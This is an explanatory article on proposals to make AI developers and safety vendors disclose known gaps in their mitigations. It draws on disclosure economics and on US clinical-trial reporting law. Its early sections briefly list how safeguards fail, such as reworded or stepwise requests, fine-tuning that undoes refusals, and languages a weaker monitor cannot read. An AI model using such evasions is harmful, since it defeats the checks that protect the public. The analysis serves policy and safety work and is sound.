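# Mandatory disclosure of known gaps in AI safety mitigations

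## What a gap in a safety mitigation is and what disclosing it would involve

Mandatory disclosure of known gaps is a proposed form of AI regulation that would require companies to record, and in most versions to publish, the failures they know their safety measures do not prevent. It would apply to frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and to safety vendors, which sell products such as content filters for others to deploy. Both test their own safety measures and often find where they fail. They mostly decide for themselves how much of this to disclose, whether in a system card (the public report a developer issues with a model) or in a sales brochure.

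The field usually calls a safety measure a *mitigation*. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, and collects 831 examples from 13 published frameworks. The examples range from board oversight to account checks, and include documenting a system's limitations. Known gaps mostly concern the narrower class of measures that act on the model or its users, such as training a model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, or monitoring accounts.

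By this definition, a mitigation "reduces" risk, so some risk may remain once all the mitigations are in place. This is the residual risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends that frontier AI developers handle it as engineers in older safety-critical industries already do. The developer documents what it did about each residual risk, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept what is left or spend more on reducing it. A disclosure duty would require the developer to share part of that record outside the company.

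### Kinds of mitigation and how each can fail

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of frontier developers. Its *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) sorts the measures that members use or study into five kinds and discusses the measures' weaknesses fairly openly.

| Kind of mitigation | How it works | One limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | The developer keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by removing it from the training data | A user can put the knowledge back, in the prompt or through further training |
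| Behavioural alignment | The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests | A reworded request, or one broken into steps, can get past the refusal |
| Detection and intervention | Automated classifiers watch inputs and outputs, then block or flag the bad ones | A user can spread a harmful task over several harmless-looking requests or accounts |
| Access control | The developer verifies users and reserves some capabilities for trusted ones | Attackers may open multiple accounts, or get in through a trusted user who has a less guarded version |
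| Support for the wider ecosystem | The developer gives governments and others information and tools for defence | The developer does not control whether anyone acts on them |

Some of these weaknesses are severe. According to the Forum, further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo a model's refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists similar weaknesses, including content filters that are "vulnerable to some attacks" and human overseers who tend to trust the system too much.

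A known gap is a specific fact about how a mitigation fails, such as which inputs get through a particular filter and how often. Outsiders usually lack these facts, even though they know that filters can fail.

Developers also stack their mitigations. The model may still refuse a request that gets past a filter, so a gap in one layer need not be a gap in the whole system. The Forum advises testing controls both singly and in combination, because parts that work in isolation can fail together. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gives the example of an attacker who converses with a capable model in a language or code that the weaker monitoring model does not understand. A useful disclosure therefore has to specify whether a failure rate applies to one layer or to all of them combined.

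### Tested, untested and out of scope

For any given way a mitigation might fail, the developer may have tested for that failure and found that the mitigation prevents it, tested and found that it does not, or never run the test. Or the failure may lie outside the mitigation's stated scope, as when a user asks about explosives and the filter was built for biological weapons.

Known gaps are failures that the developer found but did not fix, and failures it knows it never tested for. A failure that nobody has thought of is also a gap, but no rule can make a company publish it. Failures outside the stated scope are a difficult case, because they mislead nobody as long as the scope is written where a buyer will read it. If the product is named "biosecurity filter" and the scope is in an appendix, they mislead almost everybody.

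"Tested and prevented" is a statistical claim, not a guarantee of safety. If a mitigation lets through a fraction *p* of harmful requests and a tester tries *n* independent ones, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test set, and a true failure rate of one in a hundred, that chance is 0.5%, so a clean result is good evidence that the rate is lower. With a true rate of one in a thousand, the chance is 59%, so the tester will more often than not see no failures, even though the mitigation will let through about a thousand of every million harmful requests.

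Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a run of 520 prompts with no failures shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. This bound assumes that the prompts are independent, but test prompts often come from a few templates. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 related prompts per template, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts. The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test, so the accurate entry for a type of request that the test left out is "not tested".

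### A filter with ten families of input

A hypothetical example shows how much this leaves open to interpretation. A developer builds a filter to block requests for help with dangerous biology and tests it on ten families of input, each a different way of making the request, such as a plain question, a role-play or a translation into a rare language. The filter blocks 98% of the requests in seven families and 60% in the other three.

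Suppose a filter blocks 98% of attacks from each of seven attack families and 60% from each of three others. The developer could report only the first seven and write 98%, which is accurate for those seven. The plain average over all ten is (7 × 98 + 3 × 60) / 10 = 86.6%. An attacker who can choose the family can pick one of the other three, where the block rate is 60%.

A mitigation that blocks 98% of requests in a strong family and 60% in a weak one lets through 2% and 40%, a twentyfold difference. Attackers can also try again. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%, in a weak family and about 10% in a strong one. Attackers do not need to know which families are weak, because one try in each of the ten gets at least one request through 81% of the time.

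The average also gives all ten families equal weight, as if they were equally common. If 95% of the harmful requests that actually arrive belong to the seven strong families, the filter blocks 96.1% of them. That figure is useful for judging the risk of casual misuse, but not the risk from a determined attacker. Publishing the rate for each family lets readers choose the figure relevant to their own question.

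Real safeguards are uneven in a similar way. AISI reported that experts could need far more effort to break the same model's safeguards on biological misuse than on other subjects. Even within one category of misuse, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the safeguards).

Research on clinical trials has terms that help describe how the three weak families might go unreported. *Pre-registration* means recording what will be tested, how, and what counts as failure before the results are known. In this example, the record would be a dated plan that lists ten families and, say, a pass mark of 95%. A *registry* is a public database that holds such plans under fixed identifiers and dates every later change. *Outcome switching* means dropping planned measurements from the final report, or adding new ones, without saying so. A developer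 that planned to test ten families and reported only seven would be switching outcomes, and without the plan on record no outsider could tell its report from a complete one. *Publication bias* arises across studies, when favourable results are published more often than unfavourable ones. A vendor that tests five filters and writes up only the best contributes to it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes pre-registration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

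### What a disclosure rule has to settle

To turn "disclose known gaps" into a rule, somebody has to decide who must report what, when, and to whom, who checks the reports, and what happens to those who do not comply. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, make the general point that disclosure is not binary. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, derived a similar set of choices from a study of eighteen disclosure policies, on matters from cereal labels to factory emissions.

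A vendor may build a filter that a customer then configures, so it can be unclear which of them should report a gap. Cofone and Strandburg, who write about systems that make decisions about people, such as loan scoring, would split the duty between designers, who calculate the error rates, and deployers, who must obtain and publish them.

Their starting point for what to report is the "error profile", the pattern of error rates across groups of people. For a filter, the nearest equivalent is block rates by family. They argue that companies can publish error profiles without helping applicants to game the system or giving away trade secrets. The claim about gaming is weaker for a filter, since details of specific safeguards could expose vulnerabilities, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns. They also argue that a company's inability to produce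 an error profile for a system that matters is itself informative, and this applies better to filters. A rule that made companies write "not tested" would reveal that inability.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should report test results from both before and after mitigations are applied, because either set alone can mislead. In post-mitigation tests, a dangerous model behind a good filter may look the same as a harmless model until someone bypasses the filter.

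The apparent size of a gap also depends on how it is measured. US factories must report the pounds of listed chemicals that they release, but the law lets them choose among estimating techniques. Fung and colleagues note that a change of technique sometimes produced a sudden fall in reported pollution without a matching fall in actual pollution. The filter's results could be changed in the same way. If a developer merged one weak family with two strong ones of equal size, a 60% block rate could be reported as 85%. Agreed units would prevent this, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that shared metrics for judging safeguards were scarce.

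A rule could require a company to report before testing, when it releases a product, at fixed intervals, or whenever something changes. Fung and colleagues suggest that disclosures should be updated as often as the underlying risk changes, which is why restaurants get hygiene grades several times a year and schools get report cards once a year.

The disclosure might go to the public, paying customers, vetted researchers or a regulator. Bowen and colleagues recommend giving the detailed results to approved government bodies. Where the information appears also matters. Many places keep restaurant inspection results in government files, but Los Angeles County has required restaurants to post a letter grade in the window since 1998. Early research cited by Fung and colleagues found that restaurants became cleaner and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell.

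That leaves checking and penalties, which older policies show can be weak in practice. US law set significant penalties for trade unions that failed to file financial reports or filed false ones, but for years the Department of Labor checked only a small percentage of reports and imposed modest fines. Many unions filed late or left out information. Fung and colleagues conclude that such policies "do not work unless they are enforced". *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rules on AI training data, and adds that disclosures must contain enough information for someone to act on.

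### Why the evidence comes mostly from medicine

Most of what is known about whether disclosure duties work comes from clinical trials. Drug companies, like AI developers, test their own products and have a stake in the result. Kaur points out that regulators once took the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and that disasters such as thalidomide led to the modern demand for larger, pre-registered trials. Researchers have now spent two decades auditing the duties to register trials and post their results. Registration makes these audits possible because researchers can compare the registered plan with the published paper and count what is missing.

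The comparison with drugs is limited because AI systems face adversaries. If a developer publishes that a filter fails on encoded text, adversaries might use that information to make it fail more often. Publishing that a drug fails in patients over seventy does not have this effect.

AI systems also change after testing, whereas a drug on the pharmacy shelf is the same molecule that went through the trial. Developers keep patching their models while attackers look for new ways in, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a "cat and mouse" game, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that safeguards can lose effectiveness during deployment. A block rate of 98% measured in March may be too high or too low by June. A trial registry can mostly rely on one plan and one set of final results per trial, but a registry of mitigations would need a new entry each time the filter, or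 the attacks on it, changed enough to matter.

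## Why developers may stay silent, and why a duty to disclose may discourage testing

If buyers assumed the worst about every company that kept quiet, companies would voluntarily disclose most of what they know, and a mandatory rule would add little. Economists made this argument about ordinary goods in the early 1980s, but it rests on conditions that AI mitigations mostly do not meet. Later work raised a different objection to mandatory rules: a company can avoid having anything to disclose by not testing.

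### Unravelling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100. The seller may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, a buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and discloses the true number.

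Economists call this *unravelling*, because silence becomes unprofitable for the best sellers first and then for those below them. Suppose the quality of filters is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and buyers pay what they think a filter is worth. If every seller is silent, buyers pay for the average quality, 0.5, so every seller above 0.5 does better by disclosing. The average among the silent sellers is then 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 disclose too. This continues until every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose.

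Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom notes that this requires the strong assumption that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

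Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, up to that limit. If readers of a system card would take in only seven figures, a developer with the ten-family filter described earlier would report the block rates for the seven strong families. A sceptical reader could infer that the other three rates were no higher than 98%, but not that they were 60%.

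### When disclosure has a cost

Verifying a test result costs money, and publishing it may help rivals or attackers. Even a small cost stops the unravelling partway. In the Stanford lecture slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith credits this version of the argument to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983).

Let *x* be the quality of a seller's filter and *c* the cost of disclosing it. A seller who discloses ends up with *x* − *c*. A seller who stays silent gets the average quality of all the silent sellers, because that is what buyers will pay. At some threshold *T* the two are equal:

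*T* − *c* = E[*x* | *x* ≤ *T*]

The right-hand side is the average quality of sellers at or below the threshold. If quality is uniform from 0 to 1, that average is *T*/2, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2 and *T* = 2*c*.

If disclosure costs 0.1, the bottom fifth of sellers therefore stay silent. Buyers pay 0.1 for a filter from a silent seller, so a seller whose filter is worth 0.15 does better by staying silent than by disclosing, which would net only 0.05. The threshold is twice the cost because each seller who stays silent raises the average value of the silent group's filters, which makes silence more attractive to the next seller up. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody discloses.

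Buyers are right on average, because silent sellers' filters are worth 0.1 on average. But buyers cannot tell a filter worth 0.02 from one worth 0.18, and silent sellers have the most serious gaps.

Developers' silence does not by itself justify a legal duty to disclose. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) concludes that markets produce more disclosure than is socially optimal, and finds no support for a mandatory rule. It also cautions that this result seems to depend on special features of the model, such as the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent quality. Smith partly explains the result by noting that disclosure does not change the average price, so sellers as a group lose whatever they spend on it, although the information may still benefit others. Those benefits to others matter a good deal for AI mitigations, because the people harmed when a biosecurity filter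 fails are mostly not its customers, and the filter's price does not reflect what the information would be worth to them.

### Which assumptions fail for AI mitigations

Unlike the apple seller, who knows how many apples are in the box, a developer may not know how its filter handles encoded text. If a developer says nothing about encoded text, outsiders cannot tell whether it has bad results or no results, so a developer with bad results can stay silent without revealing that it has them. Smith traces this second way of stopping the unravelling to Dye (1985).

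A few companies that have not tested can make it possible for many that have tested to stay silent. Suppose again that quality is uniform from 0 to 1, and that half of all companies have not tested. Smith's formula then gives a threshold of about 0.41, so about 41% of the companies that have tested stay silent, even though disclosure is free. If only one company in ten has not tested, about 24% of those that have tested still stay silent.

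Grossman also assumes that anyone can check the seller's statement after the sale at no cost. A buyer can easily count apples, but a filter's block rate depends on who wrote the harmful prompts and how hard they tried. A customer who runs the filter for a year sees the requests it blocked but usually not the ones it missed. Grossman's example of a claim too vague to check is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and a developer's claim to have "robust safeguards" is about as hard to verify.

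When buyers cannot check quality, a warranty can give them some evidence of it, because a seller who knows the product is bad will not want to promise compensation. Grossman was surprised that sellers do not offer warranties more often, and remarked that he could buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sold burglar alarms. A filter vendor could in principle promise to pay for each harmful request that got through. But Grossman's argument requires a failure that both sides can observe, and it is simplest when the buyer cannot affect the chance of one. Many filter failures go unnoticed, and customers often configure the filters themselves.

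Finally, buyers have to know what to ask. Grossman concedes that a disclosure law appears useful when they don't, and gives the example of a house, which has so many possible defects that confirming that every part is sound would cost far more than having the seller mention the defects he knows about. A filter that can fail in many ways is more like the house than the box of apples. This is probably the theory's best argument for a duty to disclose known gaps in particular.

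### Are people sceptical enough of silence?

Unravelling also requires buyers to treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a laboratory game to test whether people do this. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who had to act either way.

Suppose the sender in such a game sees a whole number from 1 to 5. The receiver earns more by guessing it accurately, and the sender earns more when the guess is high. If the sender says nothing, a fully sceptical receiver guesses 1, so no sender gains by staying silent. If the receiver guesses 2 instead, a sender who saw a 1 gains by staying silent. If a trusting receiver guesses 3, the average of the five numbers, a sender who saw a 2 gains as well.

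In the experiment, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough, in both their actions and their stated beliefs.

Jin and colleagues report that receivers were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback", so people who repeatedly learn what was withheld may become more suspicious. Buyers of AI safety products seldom get such feedback, because a gap may stay hidden until somebody exploits it, or even afterwards. A company's procurement team may still be warier than a typical laboratory subject, though the experiment does not show by how much. A VoxEU column about the experiment suggests that policymakers help customers "understand the sound of silence", which would cost less than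 a disclosure mandate and might achieve part of the same effect.

### How a duty to disclose can reward ignorance

The discussion so far has assumed that companies already have the information. In practice, a company has to pay for testing to get it, and can choose not to. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, built a model in which each firm decides whether to learn how risky its product is. They compared a regime where firms must disclose what they learn with one where they may stay silent.

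Firms test more when they may stay silent, for two reasons. A firm that gets a bad result can keep it quiet, so it has less to lose by testing. A firm that does not test also looks worse, because buyers suspect it may be hiding a bad result. Under a mandatory rule, buyers know that a silent firm has not tested, so they assume its product carries average risk.

The numbers below are invented to show how strong the effect could be. A clean test result is worth 10 to a company, a disclosed gap costs it 30, and testing costs 2. A company that does not test earns zero. The chance of finding a gap is 0.3.

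| | Company may withhold bad results | Company must publish them |
|---|---|---|
| No gap found (probability 0.7) | 10 | 10 |
| Gap found (probability 0.3) | 0 | −30 |
| Cost of testing | −2 | −2 |
| Average outcome of testing | 5 | −4 |

Under the voluntary rule the company tests. Under the mandatory rule it does not, and nobody learns about the gap, including the company.

With the other numbers unchanged, a company benefits from testing under the mandatory rule only if the chance of finding a gap is below 0.2. Companies with reason to worry about their mitigations would stop testing while confident ones continued, which is nearly the opposite of what a regulator would want.

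Testing is less attractive in the example than in Polinsky and Shavell's model. In the example, even a free test would lose the company 2 on average, because the penalty for a published gap is so large. In their model, information always has some value to a firm under a mandatory rule, since the firm can adjust its price to what it learns. A duty to disclose still reduces testing in the model, but firms with low testing costs continue to test.

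Polinsky and Shavell show that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better, and say they could not find a neat way to characterise when. The advantage of voluntary disclosure in their model is that more firms test their products, discover they are safe and say so. The additional tests never lead a firm to publish a bad result, so this advantage is limited for a policy meant to reveal gaps.

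The example changes if the company can fix what it finds. Suppose a repair costs 20, after which the company can report a clean result worth 10. If the company may withhold bad results, it will not make the repair, because it loses nothing by staying silent and would lose 10 overall by repairing. If it must publish any gap that remains, it will make the repair, because losing 10 is better than losing 30. Testing then yields 7 − 3 − 2 = 2 on average, so the company tests after all. The objection is therefore strongest for gaps that are very expensive or impossible to fix. Polinsky and Shavell's model does not include repairs made after testing. Where it includes care in manufacturing, firms choose their level of care before they learn the risk.

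### Evidence from drug trials

Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, applied similar reasoning to medicine. In their model, a compulsory registry of trials and a voluntary database of results are together enough for full transparency. Once the public knows that a trial took place, the company can no longer explain a missing result by claiming it never ran the trial, and unravelling can then lead it to disclose the result. But the paper also found that transparency deters companies from running trials by reducing what they gain from them.

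However, evidence from one rule change suggests that a duty to disclose can increase testing. Menghan Wang, of the University of Hong Kong, studied the extension of mandatory disclosure of clinical trial results to unapproved products, when previously it had covered only approved ones. The number of new trials rose significantly, starting about a year after the change, and stayed higher. The increase came from trials of existing drugs rather than novel ones, and Wang attributes the increase to companies learning from one another's disclosed results.

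This is only partly reassuring, because drug companies need trials to get a product approved, while a filter vendor can often sell an untested filter. AI companies could well learn from rivals' failures too, but publishing a gap helps other companies and hurts the one that publishes it.

### A duty to test

One reply to the objection is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control how much firms learn, it should also make them disclose what they learn. Whether this reply works for AI depends on how much testing AI laws require.

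Existing duties to test are narrow. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and need not test whether the smoke is toxic. Polinsky and Shavell attribute these limits to regulators' imperfect knowledge. Bicycles have been around for a long time, but a regulator would have to keep revising any list of attacks on AI filters.

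A company that would rather not find anything can also run a weak test. If a filter lets through one harmful request in a hundred, a test with 50 independent prompts will show no failures 61% of the time. The company would have met its duty to test and have no known gap to report. A useful duty therefore has to specify the size and difficulty of the test, so the regulator needs to know a lot about the product.

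### A duty to list what was not tested

The other main reply is to let the company skip testing but require it to say so. In the worked example, the company avoids testing because testing costs it 4 on average and not testing costs it nothing. If disclosing that it had not tested reduced what customers paid by more than 4 in total, testing would again be the better choice.

That depends on customers caring about what vendors disclose. In Jin and colleagues' laboratory experiment, receivers were too trusting when senders stayed silent. An explicit statement is harder to overlook than a missing one, but the experiment does not show how people would respond to it. If every vendor wrote "not tested" beside the same difficult attacks, customers would have no better vendor to switch to.

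The list also has no natural end, because a filter has infinitely many untested inputs. Grossman warned that broad disclosure laws can lead sellers who fear lawsuits to disclose so much, some of it irrelevant, that the disclosures are too noisy to reveal quality. A vendor could list 400 untested attacks and bury the three that matter. A common list of attack families would help, though somebody would have to maintain it. The risk of being sued for hiding bad news can also crowd out favourable disclosures, as Marinovic and Varas (2016) found in *No news is good news*. They still conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information out.

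A company may also test, find a gap and still report "not tested". Polinsky and Shavell's mandatory regime works only if the state can find out, at least some of the time, what a firm knows. They assume that the state can do this because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath, but that private auditors cannot. Registering tests before they begin would give investigators a record, but an engineer can try a few dozen prompts informally before deciding which tests to register.

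Strict liability would reduce the incentive to stay ignorant without relying on either list. A strictly liable firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers who expect full compensation do not need to know the risk, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. If customers can take precautions and lose compensation when they don't, the firm even has a motive to disclose bad news. But strict liability works only if victims can trace the harm to the failed mitigation and the company can afford to pay. Both are doubtful for the worst misuse of AI.

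## The US law that requires clinical trial results to be posted

Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of certain clinical trials to register each trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry run by the National Library of Medicine, and later post the results there, whether or not they are favourable. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, can fine sponsors that do not comply. This is one of the closest existing parallels to the duty proposed for AI mitigations.

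The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 left much doubt about which trials had to report. The government settled most of it in a regulation known as the Final Rule, which took effect in January 2017 and appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016).

### Which trials the law covers

The law covers trials that assign people to a treatment, rather than only observing them, and that test a drug, biological product or device the FDA regulates. The trial must also have a link to the United States, such as a participating hospital there. The law leaves out phase 1 drug trials, which are the earliest tests in people, and small studies of whether a device is feasible. Since the Final Rule, sponsors have also had to post results for products that the FDA has not approved.

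Most studies in the registry fall outside these limits, so a registered trial without posted results is often legal. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary FDA analysis in which fewer than 15% of the registered studies begun between January 2017 and January 2023 appeared to be covered.

The registry's *Frequently Asked Questions* page confirms that the duty is the same for every type of sponsor, including universities and government agencies. Each trial has exactly one "responsible party", which is the sponsor unless the sponsor passes the role to a lead researcher who controls the data and has the right to publish it. An AI rule could assign responsibility the same way when a vendor builds a filter and a customer configures it.

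### What sponsors must post, and when

The responsible party must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The entry describes the trial's design and lists all primary outcomes (the measurements that matter most) and secondary outcomes. The responsible party must update the entry at least once a year, and earlier versions stay public.

A three-week grace period does little harm in a trial that lasts for years, because hardly any results exist by then. But a developer can test a filter in an afternoon, so the same grace period would let it see the results before writing the plan.

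Results are due one year after the primary completion date, which is the day researchers collect the last data for the primary outcome. They are still due if the trial stops early. The sponsor must report results for each primary and secondary outcome and label any outcome that it added later. It must also report all deaths, all serious adverse events, and any other adverse event that affected more than 5% of the people in any arm. The sponsor must also post the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, but it may black out trade secrets.

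A company that is seeking approval for a product, or may seek it later, can delay posting results for up to two years by filing a certificate before the deadline. The two years run from the filing date, so if the company files just before the deadline, the public may wait almost three years after the trial's primary completion. Sponsors can also ask for an extension for good cause, more than once if necessary. Many AI models would be obsolete before results appeared on such a timetable.

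Staff at the National Library of Medicine then check the submission for completeness, errors and inconsistencies. The sponsor has 25 days to correct any problems the staff find in the results. The Final Rule states that going through this review is no defence against a charge of breaking the law.

### From a first letter to a daily fine

In March 2026 the FDA wrote to Duchesnay, a Canadian drug company, about a trial of a treatment for nausea in pregnant adolescents. Duchesnay had entered results in the registry's system in June 2022 but had never finished submitting them, which legally counts as not submitting them. The letter was a *pre-notice*, the first formal step in enforcement. In it, the FDA asked the company to check its records, post whatever was due and reply within 30 days.

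If the FDA then decides that the sponsor has broken the law, it issues a public *notice of noncompliance*, and the sponsor has another 30 days to correct the violation. The sponsor faces a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day the violation continues after those 30 days. Both limits rise with inflation. If the federal health department funds the trial, it must also withhold the rest of the grant and any future grants from a grantee that has not posted what the law requires.

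The daily fines cannot begin until the FDA has issued a notice, so a sponsor can be years late and owe no daily fines if the FDA never sends one. A year of fines at the basic rate would come to $3.65 million for one trial, enough to worry most sponsors. But if a sponsor thinks it has a one in a thousand chance of paying for a full year, the expected cost is $3,650, which may be less than the cost of the staff time needed to prepare the results.

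### How many trials report

*Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) is the main audit from before the Final Rule. An algorithm identified 13,327 trials that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and were highly likely to be covered by the law. Sponsors had posted results within a year for 13.4% of them, and for 38.3% by September 2013.

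The algorithm included many trials that were not required to report results. From a sample, the team estimated that these made up 45% of the industry-funded trials, 6% of those funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and 9% of the rest. If those shares hold for the whole set, about a third of the 13,327 trials did not have to report, and the true figures are better than the published ones. Still, even if every on-time report came from a trial that had to report, only about 20% of the trials with that duty met the deadline.

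The Final Rule added fields to the registry that make covered trials easier to identify. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used these fields to search all 316,342 studies in the registry in September 2019. It excluded trials whose status depended on confidential information and 666 whose sponsors had certificates of delay, which left 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of these, late for 964, and not at all for 1,523.

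The third count comes from the FDA, which announced in April 2026 that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to be covered by the law and past their deadline had no results posted.

| Count | Trials included | Submitted within a year | Submitted at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 13,327, ended 2008–2012, probably covered | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209, covered and due by September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
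| FDA | Probably covered and past the deadline in 2026 | Not published | 70.4% |

The three counts measure different things, so the rise from 38% to 70% in the last column is not reliable evidence of steady progress. The first count includes many trials with no duty to report, which lowers its figure. Some of the rise is probably real, though, and Califf and colleagues say that industry has improved year after year.

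The analyses also allowed sponsors different amounts of time. In the study by DeVito and colleagues, 41% of trials had submitted results by the legal deadline, and an estimated half had done so by day 424, 59 days later. Anderson's team gave the oldest trials in its set more than five years, while the earliest of DeVito's trials came due in January 2018. The FDA has not said what period its analysis covers or how many of the trials concerned devices, as the law firm King & Spalding pointed out.

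The reporting rate also depends on how permitted delays are counted. If DeVito and colleagues had counted the 666 trials with certificates as late, the on-time rate they reported would have been about 35%. A reporting rate for AI mitigations would need to come with the same details, or a developer could improve its rate by asking for more extensions.

### Why companies report more often than universities

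The audits found that drug companies complied better than other sponsors, though many people would expect them to be the worst offenders because they have the most to lose from a bad result. DeVito and colleagues calculated that the odds of reporting on time were 3.08 times as high for industry sponsors as for sponsors outside both industry and the US government, after adjusting for factors such as a trial's phase and location. If a university had a 30% chance of reporting a trial on time, a company running a similar trial would have a chance of about 57%. US government trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%, though there were only 194 of them.

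Experience had an even stronger association with compliance. The odds of reporting on time were almost 12 times as high for the quarter of trials whose sponsors had registered the most studies as for the quarter whose sponsors had registered the fewest. A sponsor with hundreds of trials is likely to have staff who know the system, while at a university the job may fall to a researcher who does it once and then moves to another post. Califf and colleagues cite interviews in which trial staff said that confusion about the requirements was the main difficulty and that a central office with experience of the registry was one of the keys to success.

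Companies also have a more immediate reason to keep their records in order, because they must certify that they have met the registry's requirements when they apply to market a product, as the law firm McDermott notes in *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. This reminds them of a duty that is easy to miss. Two lawyers whom Al-Faruque (2026) interviewed for *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* said that manufacturers and researchers tend to think first of publishing in a journal and may not know that they must also post results. Universities still do worse than companies, even though the threat to withhold grants should worry them more. Evidently, a penalty that exists only on paper has not been enough to make universities build the offices they need to comply.

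The picture of industry is otherwise favourable, but a company's overdue trial is more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. The audit does not show why. Companies that handle deadlines well may miss them mainly when they have a reason to, or when they are about to fold.

The finding about experience suggests that large AI developers would cope with a reporting duty better than small safety vendors, even if both were equally willing to report.

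### What the FDA has done about missing results

The lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026) report in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* that by April 2026 the FDA had issued 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight notices of noncompliance since 2021. That is about 18 pre-notices a year, whereas a single audit in 2019 found more than 1,500 trials without results.

The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA in 2023 to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, publish them, and fine sponsors that ignored them. In February 2024 the FDA agreed to publish pre-notices, which it had started doing two months earlier, but refused to commit to sending more of them or to imposing fines. It has limited staff for this work, and other compliance programmes need them too. No software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so staff have to check confidential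 files by hand. To impose a fine, the FDA must prove the breach, and the sponsor can demand a hearing and then appeal, eventually to a federal court.

The letter also mentions more than 430 inspections since 2017 that found few breaches, which is hard to reconcile with DeVito's result. The FDA chooses whom to inspect, so the sponsors it visits may be better organised than the rest. Sponsors may also tidy up their records once an inspector arrives.

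On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders, which come before the formal steps, to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. They were linked to more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or had not finished the quality review. The number of recipients was more than nine times the number of pre-notices the FDA had sent in 13 years.

In November, Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the FDA had written to Duchesnay and Addex in October. Duchesnay had received its pre-notice in March, so the letter it got in October was probably a formal notice.

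The FDA has apparently never fined anyone under this law. In July 2026 the FDA's public table of notices showed no penalty against any of the eight recipients, and no report of a fine had appeared by early December. Mezzion Pharma, one of the eight, had received its notice in January, and the table still showed no response letter. In its 2020 guidance, the FDA said it "generally intends to seek civil money penalties" if a sponsor has not acted within 30 days of a notice, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists.

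### Does weak enforcement explain weak compliance?

DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. They argued that compliance would improve only when regulators fined sponsors routinely. They also found that the share of trials reporting results on time had stopped rising by July 2018, six months after the first deadlines under the Final Rule.

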